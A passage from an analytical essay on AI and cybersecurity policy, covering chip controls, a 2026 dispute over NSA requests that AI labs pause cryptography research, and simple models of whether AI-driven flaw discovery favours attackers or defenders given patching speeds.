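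A related proposal was to build controls into the chips. A chip might release a copy of a trained model only if it first deleted the original, so that the number of copies stayed fixed. Other chips might keep records for an auditor. But secure chips cost more, and buyers would have to trust manufacturers not to hide weaknesses in them.

Governments have since taken some steps to limit who has the capability. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, an order by President Biden required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export restrictions may have slowed Beijing-based Moonshot but did not stop it from producing K3.1 Pro.

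Hardware monitoring works best for finding the few organisations that can train a leading model. It is much less useful for finding people who run one, because running a model takes little computing, as the low cost of the Zero Energy runs showed. Some training runs are also too small for a monitor to notice. Somebody with a hundred processors would have needed only about 12 days to train the adversary that beat KataGo.

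The 2018 report mostly raised questions about the law. It asked whether a developer should be liable when somebody misuses its system, whether hacking laws cover an attacker who corrupts an AI system's training data instead of breaking into a computer, and whether international agreements would help. The liability question shows how hard these choices are. If the provider of a hosted model had to compensate the library for a robbery that its model made possible, it would have a good reason to vet customers. But a volunteer who publishes a free testing tool has no customers to vet and no money to pay damages, so the same rule might put an end to free tools, including ones that defenders rely on.

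The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, covers weapons, cryptography and some network security tools. The authors described the difficulties of regulating the last two as a lesson in poor regulation. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Governments might therefore try to apply the same controls to AI, but the authors thought they should avoid such controls or adopt them only "very cautiously".

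Two past attempts to restrict adversaries through export controls also created problems for defenders. In the 1990s, American export rules led software companies to ship weaker encryption abroad. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak version, which put users at risk, including those in the United States, long after the rules had changed. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software", and security researchers complained that the wording also covered their work reporting flaws. The members later added exemptions.

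### The dispute over cryptography

By late 2026 people were again arguing over control of cryptography, this time because AI had become good at finding weaknesses in it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, is secure only if nobody can recover two large prime numbers from their product. A large enough quantum computer could do so, so NIST has published *post-quantum* standards based on different mathematical problems.

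A weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix than Bookslip's missing check because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Everyone has to move to another encryption method, which can take years. The move also won't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to read once an attack exists.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and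 Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and that nobody had broken RSA's standard 2,048-bit version.

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had held back such work since October and Google since November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Several news organisations had reported the request, citing unnamed sources, so some slowdown probably happened, but it is uncertain how formal it was.

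Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the NSA was also considering wider rules. The rules could require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*. They could also limit commercial users' use of AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. These proposals closely match three of the 2018 ideas. Clearances would restrict hazardous work to trusted people, the first look would be a risk assessment before publication, and the limit on commercial users would be a condition of access to hosted models. Unlike in the 2018 ideas, a government agency would make the decisions.

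The case for restriction starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and spies could steal a discovery from their computers. If nobody in America makes the discovery until people have replaced the old encryption, there is nothing to steal in the meantime. On this view, the pause could end once the research posed less of a threat.

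Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts part of this argument. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about *publishing* a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People have reason to trust a cryptographic method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

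In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made much the same case. They said that they test what their models can do in cryptography before release, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. They announced no pause, but said both companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

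Others went further in defence of openness. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on researchers could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also insist that research controls would damage national security. Green had argued more optimistically in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at testing cryptographic methods, because the world is just now choosing and adopting new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

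Anthropic, OpenAI and NSA all want people to move to post-quantum cryptography quickly, and none of them proposes publishing the attacks. The two companies also accept limits on what customers can do with their models. The three mainly disagree about whether the companies themselves should keep looking for weaknesses.

A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a hostile state finds a weakness by itself, and that without a warning everyone is still using the affected encryption when it does. If American companies look first and warn people, only a share *u* still uses it by then, but there is an additional chance *s* that the state obtains the weakness by theft. The research reduces the expected harm if

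*u* × (*p* + *s*) < *p*.

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 5%, the research helps as long as fewer than two thirds of users are still exposed. If *s* is 30%, it helps only if fewer than a quarter are. So Goldwasser's argument is strongest when other countries are likely to make the discovery anyway, and the NSA's is strongest when the companies are easy to steal from. Both arguments also depend on how quickly people change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline for doing so forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer.

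The warning itself caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people who lacked details speculated that RSA was already broken, or that banks would be vulnerable within days. The companies had to explain that the weaknesses were no immediate threat, did not affect the new standards, and were unrelated to papers on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. They still did not name the affected systems, which may keep attackers from knowing where to look but also prevents banks from knowing which of their systems to replace first.

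The NSA is also an awkward choice to receive the first look. It protects the government's communications and breaks other people's codes, so it could use a new weakness as well as be harmed by it, and may want to keep some findings secret for longer than defenders would. VandeHei also reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of the cooperation as proactive. Brundage and colleagues wanted people who restrict openness to explain themselves in public so that others could judge their reasons. Outsiders can't do that here because the government hasn't published a list of the models it rejected.

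## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In the dispute over cryptography, whether attackers or defenders would gain more depended on who would find a weakness first and how quickly people would change their encryption. The same question applies to ordinary software, and Brundage and colleagues left it open in 2018. The data from 2026 suggest that attackers are gaining for now, mostly against people who patch slowly. They are much weaker evidence about who will gain once both sides have used AI for years.

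### The case for defenders

In March 2018, Bruce Schneier argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, on Schneier on Security, that AI could help defence more than attack. He thought attackers were ahead because they could rely more on computers, which can repeat an attack on millions of machines within moments. Defence relies more on people, who have to tell real attacks from false alarms and decide what to do, and people are slow and get bored. If AI took over such tasks, he argued, defenders would gain more because human slowness was holding them back more. Schneier expected to be wrong about many of the details, and thought AI would probably also bring new, unforeseeable asymmetries.

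For software flaws in particular, the case for defenders has four premises:

1. Makers can search their own code before they release it.
2. They have the source code and more computing power than most attackers.
3. Each fix removes a flaw for good.
4. The stock of flaws is limited, so enough searching may run it down.

If Bookslip's volunteers run a model on a new version overnight and fix what it finds before release, those flaws never reach a library. But this doesn't fix flaws in versions that people already use, and it costs money. A reader of Schneier's essay replied that attackers would keep the advantage unless companies paid for AI testing as a normal part of development, and doubted that companies would do so.

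Makers of closed programs have an advantage because they have the source code, while outsiders see only the compiled version, which is harder to read. Defenders of open-source software lack this advantage, since attackers can read the same code. Having more computing power also helps defenders less than one might expect, because an attacker needs only one flaw. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, but a lucky attacker might spend a small fraction of that. But a single search by OpenAI can protect everyone who runs Linux, so the cost per user is tiny.

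A fix removes a flaw for good only if it is correct and people install it. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig thinks defenders are at a lasting disadvantage. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* quotes him as saying that AI improves where results are easy to check, and that "Offense has the cheapest verifier." An attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit works, much as AlphaGo Zero could tell who had won a game. The volunteers have to check that a patch removes the flaw and that Bookslip still does everything the libraries need. This may mean that AI improves faster at attacking than at repairing. But makers can use the attacker's quick test too, by running an exploit on their own machines to confirm that a flaw is real.

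Whether the stock of flaws shrinks depends on how fast people add new ones. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a large program, and flaws last four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated. The program then contains about 100 × 4 = 400 flaws at any time. If AI cuts the average lifetime to one year, the stock falls to 100. If AI also lets programmers write three times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the stock rises to 300. Better searching can therefore shrink the stock a great deal, but can't eliminate it while people keep adding flaws.

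### The case for attackers

The case for attackers also has four premises:

1. One flaw is enough for an attacker, while a defender has to remove them all.
2. A published patch reveals what it fixes.
3. People install patches slowly.
4. Many devices never get them.

One flaw may be enough to enter a network, but an intruder usually has to take several more steps, and a defender can interrupt any of them. According to the *M-Trends 2026 Report* from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, organisations noticed the first signs themselves in 52% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43%. But the median time that intruders went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of spies and of North Koreans working under false identities.

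A patch gives attackers information, but they ignore most patches. According to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, fewer than 1% of disclosed flaws pose a confirmed risk of remote attack. Even news of a flaw can help attackers more than defenders. When Schneier said in 2026 that defence, like attack, now always gets better, *Zero Day Clock* (jericho.blog, 2026) objected that a defender who hears of a zero-day without any details can do little, while an attacker learns which program to examine.

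Automatic updates help with slow installation, but not with devices whose makers have stopped issuing patches. AI that is better at finding flaws won't solve either problem.

### When both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who both co-wrote the 2018 report, argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as both sides invest more, even if neither pulls ahead. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders once it is high enough.

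A simplified version shows why. Suppose each side has the same chance *p* of finding any particular flaw, and whether one side finds it doesn't affect the other. The attacker can use a flaw that only the attacker has found, which happens with probability

*p* × (1 − *p*).

For a program with 20 flaws, this gives:

| Chance of finding each flaw, for both sides | Share of flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
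|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 85% |
| 50% | 25% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 9% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |

When *p*, the share of flaws each side finds, rises from 10% to 50%, the attacker gains even though both sides improve equally. Above 50%, further improvement helps the defender. But because an attacker needs only one flaw, the defender is no safer at 90% than at 10%. The defender becomes reasonably safe only when both sides find nearly all the flaws.

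The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that everyone installs the patch. If both sides use similar models, they will often find the same flaws, and who looks first will matter more. If a device never gets patches, a flaw stays usable whether or not the maker has found it, so when both sides search harder, the only effect is to give the attacker more flaws to choose from.

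### From 30 days to two

Suppose again that 1,000 libraries use Bookslip, and that the volunteers publish a patch. Every ten days, half of the libraries that still lack it install it, so 500 remain exposed after ten days, 250 after 20 and 125 after 30. After *t* days the exposed share is

0.5^(*t*/10).

If half of the remaining unpatched libraries install a patch every 10 days, 125 out of 1,000 are still exposed when criminals take 30 days to write an exploit. If AI cuts that time to two days, about 870 are still exposed, even though the libraries patch just as fast as before. To reduce that number to 125 by the second day, half of the remaining libraries would have to install the patch every 16 hours.

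The change is smaller if people patch slowly to begin with:

| Exploit arrives after | Exposed, if half of the rest patch every 10 days | Exposed, if half of the rest patch every 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% | 62% |
| 2 days | 87% | 97% |

I chose 43 days because it is the median in Verizon's 2026 figures, though real patching won't follow such a smooth curve. Faster exploits increase the risk most for organisations that patch fairly quickly, because they used to be safe by day 30, while those that take months were already exposed.

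Faster patching can't protect devices that never get the patch. If 200 of the 1,000 libraries never install it and the others behave as before, about 900 are exposed at day two and 300 at day 30. The number can't fall below 200, however fast the others install it.

Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* recommends measuring patching speed by this halving time, because an average can improve while exposure doesn't. The company, which sells such measurements, also advises calculating it separately for different kinds of equipment and for flaws that attackers already exploit. One curve for a whole organisation could hide a group of machines that nobody patches.

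### Minus seven days, 44 days and ten hours

Published figures for the time to exploit differ enormously, even when they are attributed to the same Mandiant report. Claw Times attributes a figure of 44 days to Mandiant, while FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* gives ten hours. Mandiant's own report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), estimates a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier means of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

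The mean can be minus seven days even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch, because a few zero-days that spies used quietly for months can pull it down a long way. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. VulnCheck counted 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Attackers had exploited almost 30% of them by the day they entered the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of flaws, up from 24% a year earlier, and the first known attacks on the rest came later.

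The figure of 44 days matches Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, which gives it as the average time from disclosure to the first observed attack in 2025, down from 745 days in 2020. Part of that fall may not be real, because leaving out cases where the event hasn't happened yet makes the average time look shorter than it is, as Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* explains. If first attacks were always spread evenly over the four years after disclosure, the average for flaws disclosed in 2020 would be 730 days. But an analyst at the end of 2025 could have seen only the early attacks on flaws disclosed that year, and those would average about 120 days. Flashpoint doesn't explain whether it groups flaws by year of disclosure, but if it does, the real fall is smaller than the published one.

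The ten hours probably come from Zero Day Clock, a website that measures the time from a flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database to the first working exploit. It counts negative times as zero when it calculates the median. A working exploit is not yet an attack, and an entry in the database can come well after a flaw became public. The critic at jericho.blog adds that almost nobody was recording exploitation systematically in 2018, where the site's trend begins, and that the site counts 320 zero-days for 2024 against 89 in Flashpoint's database. (The critic works on that database. Google's count for the year, 78, is close to it.)

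FoxxeLabs also writes that attackers exploit 28% of disclosed flaws within 24 hours. That can't be right, because it would mean attackers exploited more than 13,000 flaws in 2025, and VulnCheck found 884. The figure is presumably 28% of exploited flaws.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| −7 days | Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first attack, for flaws that attackers exploited |
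| 44 days | Flashpoint | Mean time from disclosure to first observed attack |
| 10 hours | Probably Zero Day Clock | Median time from database entry to first working exploit |

Using the mean instead of the median can change the result as much as using different dates. In October 2025, Tenable found that flaws took a mean of 50 days to get from disclosure to the US government's list of exploited flaws, but a median of only ten.

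The Bookslip example calculates the share of machines still unpatched when attacks begin, which none of these figures gives. Qualys comes closest, with records from 10,000 organisations over four years. Of 52 high-profile flaws with complete timelines, organisations fixed 88%, or about 46, more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had exploits for half of the 52 before disclosure, when nobody could have installed a patch. Faster patching could have made a difference for the other 26, and defenders were slower than attackers on about 20 of those. Attackers favour high-profile flaws, so defenders would do better on a typical flaw. But Qualys also found that the share of flaws still open after a week and after a month had grown, which agrees with Verizon's finding that patching has slowed.

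### Exploitation in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, compares discovery with exploitation. Disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Attackers began exploiting about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the totals as 127 for 2025 and 141 for the first eight months of 2026.

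Most of the growth came from flaws that already had patches. Excluding zero-days, attackers started exploiting two or three flaws a month in 2025 and five to seven a month in 2026. Zero-days also increased, but by a smaller proportion, despite the jump in August. Attackers seem to be gaining mainly because defenders install patches slowly, as the worked example would predict. Google describes a case in which an AI agent run by researchers found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure. If defenders fixed half of the unpatched machines every ten days, 76% would still be exposed after four days.

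Other data from the same year look better for defenders. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports VulnCheck's finding that, through the first half of 2026, attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws, and did not exploit them any faster. In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in one update, up from 309 a year earlier. The Next Web concluded that month that the expected wave of exploitation had not happened.

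These findings are compatible with Google's because VulnCheck compared AI-found flaws with the rest, whereas Google counted all exploited flaws, however they were found. Attackers who use AI to study patches can do so whether a person or an AI discovered the flaw. Google described the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early sign rather than an established trend.

Google also found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs remotely on the machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems. If so, defenders are at least focusing on the right systems.

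These totals count flaws, though, and one flaw may affect three victims or 300,000. They also vary widely by company. VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws for 2025, about seven times Google's 127, so a trend within one company's count is more reliable than a comparison between two companies. Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025. Exploits began 32% of the intrusions it investigated that year, so even a perfect defence against software flaws would not have blocked the initial entry in most of them.

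### Who gets protected first

A large defender such as Google can become safer while a village library becomes less safe. Brundage and colleagues predicted roughly this in the strategic analysis of their 2018 report. They expected governments and major corporations to adopt new defences as soon as the defences worked and were worth the cost, because these organisations have the most to lose. The worst attacks, such as one on a weapons facility, would then be among the least likely. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would get the new defences later.

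How long people wait for a defence depends partly on how general it is. A browser update protects everyone who uses that browser. If each attack needs its own defence, someone has to pay for each one, and small organisations have less money. Brundage and colleagues expected large technology companies to become safe havens for ordinary users, which would give a few companies more data and power. They also warned that governments might keep defences to themselves because of rivalry with other states.

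The 2018 paper expressed more optimism about securing computers than about protecting people from deception. Mandiant's data fit that fairly well. Fraudulent emails began 14% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 and 6% in 2025, as automatic filters improved. Over the same period, fraudulent phone calls rose to 11% and became the second most common way in. These calls can succeed without any software flaw, for example when a caller persuades a help desk to reset a password.

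The figures on patching and intrusions probably miss many of the people the 2018 report described as at risk. Mandiant's data covers organisations that call in professional investigators, and Qualys's covers those that use its products. Nobody keeps comparable records for village libraries or old phones. If large organisations are improving while small ones fall behind, these datasets could still show an overall improvement.

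### The transition and the long run

During the transition, AI can find and exploit flaws quickly, but people still use old code and old machines. In the long run, both sides will have searched existing software thoroughly, and the number of flaws in new code will matter more. Attackers may gain during the transition even if defenders gain in the long run, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

The best evidence about the transition would be the share of machines still unpatched on the day attacks begin, measured separately for large companies, small companies and households. The measure should include machines that never get the patch and track every flaw for the same period, say 90 days, so that patching doesn't look faster in recent years just because recent flaws have been tracked for less time. Counts of victims and losses would show whether the exposure leads to harm. On existing data,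 attackers are ahead in the transition, since exploits arrive sooner, patching has slowed, and attackers are exploiting more patched flaws.

The most useful test of the long-run effect would be to search the same program repeatedly, with the same effort, and record how many flaws turn up each time. The surge in disclosures can't settle the question, because we should expect one both if the stock of flaws is running down and if AI is helping people write more flawed code. Discoveries would fall again while the searching continued only if the stock were running down. In the earlier example, a program with 400 flaws would yield them at a rate of 400 a year when their average lifetime first fell to one year, and the rate would then drop towards 100.

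The overlap between separate searches also helps estimate how thorough they were. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 60 are the same, then the first team found 75% of the second team's flaws. This suggests that the program has about 100 / 0.75 = 133 flaws. In the simplified model, a 75% chance of finding each flaw is past the point where further searching starts to help defenders. But two teams with similar AI models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the overlap makes a search look more thorough than it was. The many duplicates in Anthropic's list of findings are therefore a hopeful sign, but they don't measure how thorough the search was.

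Brundage and colleagues thought that any balance between attackers and defenders would probably be short-lived, because technology and policy would keep changing. Even if flaws seemed to be getting scarce, a new kind of model could find ones that today's models all miss, showing that more remained than anyone had estimated. Flaws will also remain in old devices that get no updates, such as a camera sold in 2020, so the long-run figures should include how quickly people replace these devices as well as how quickly programmers fix new code.
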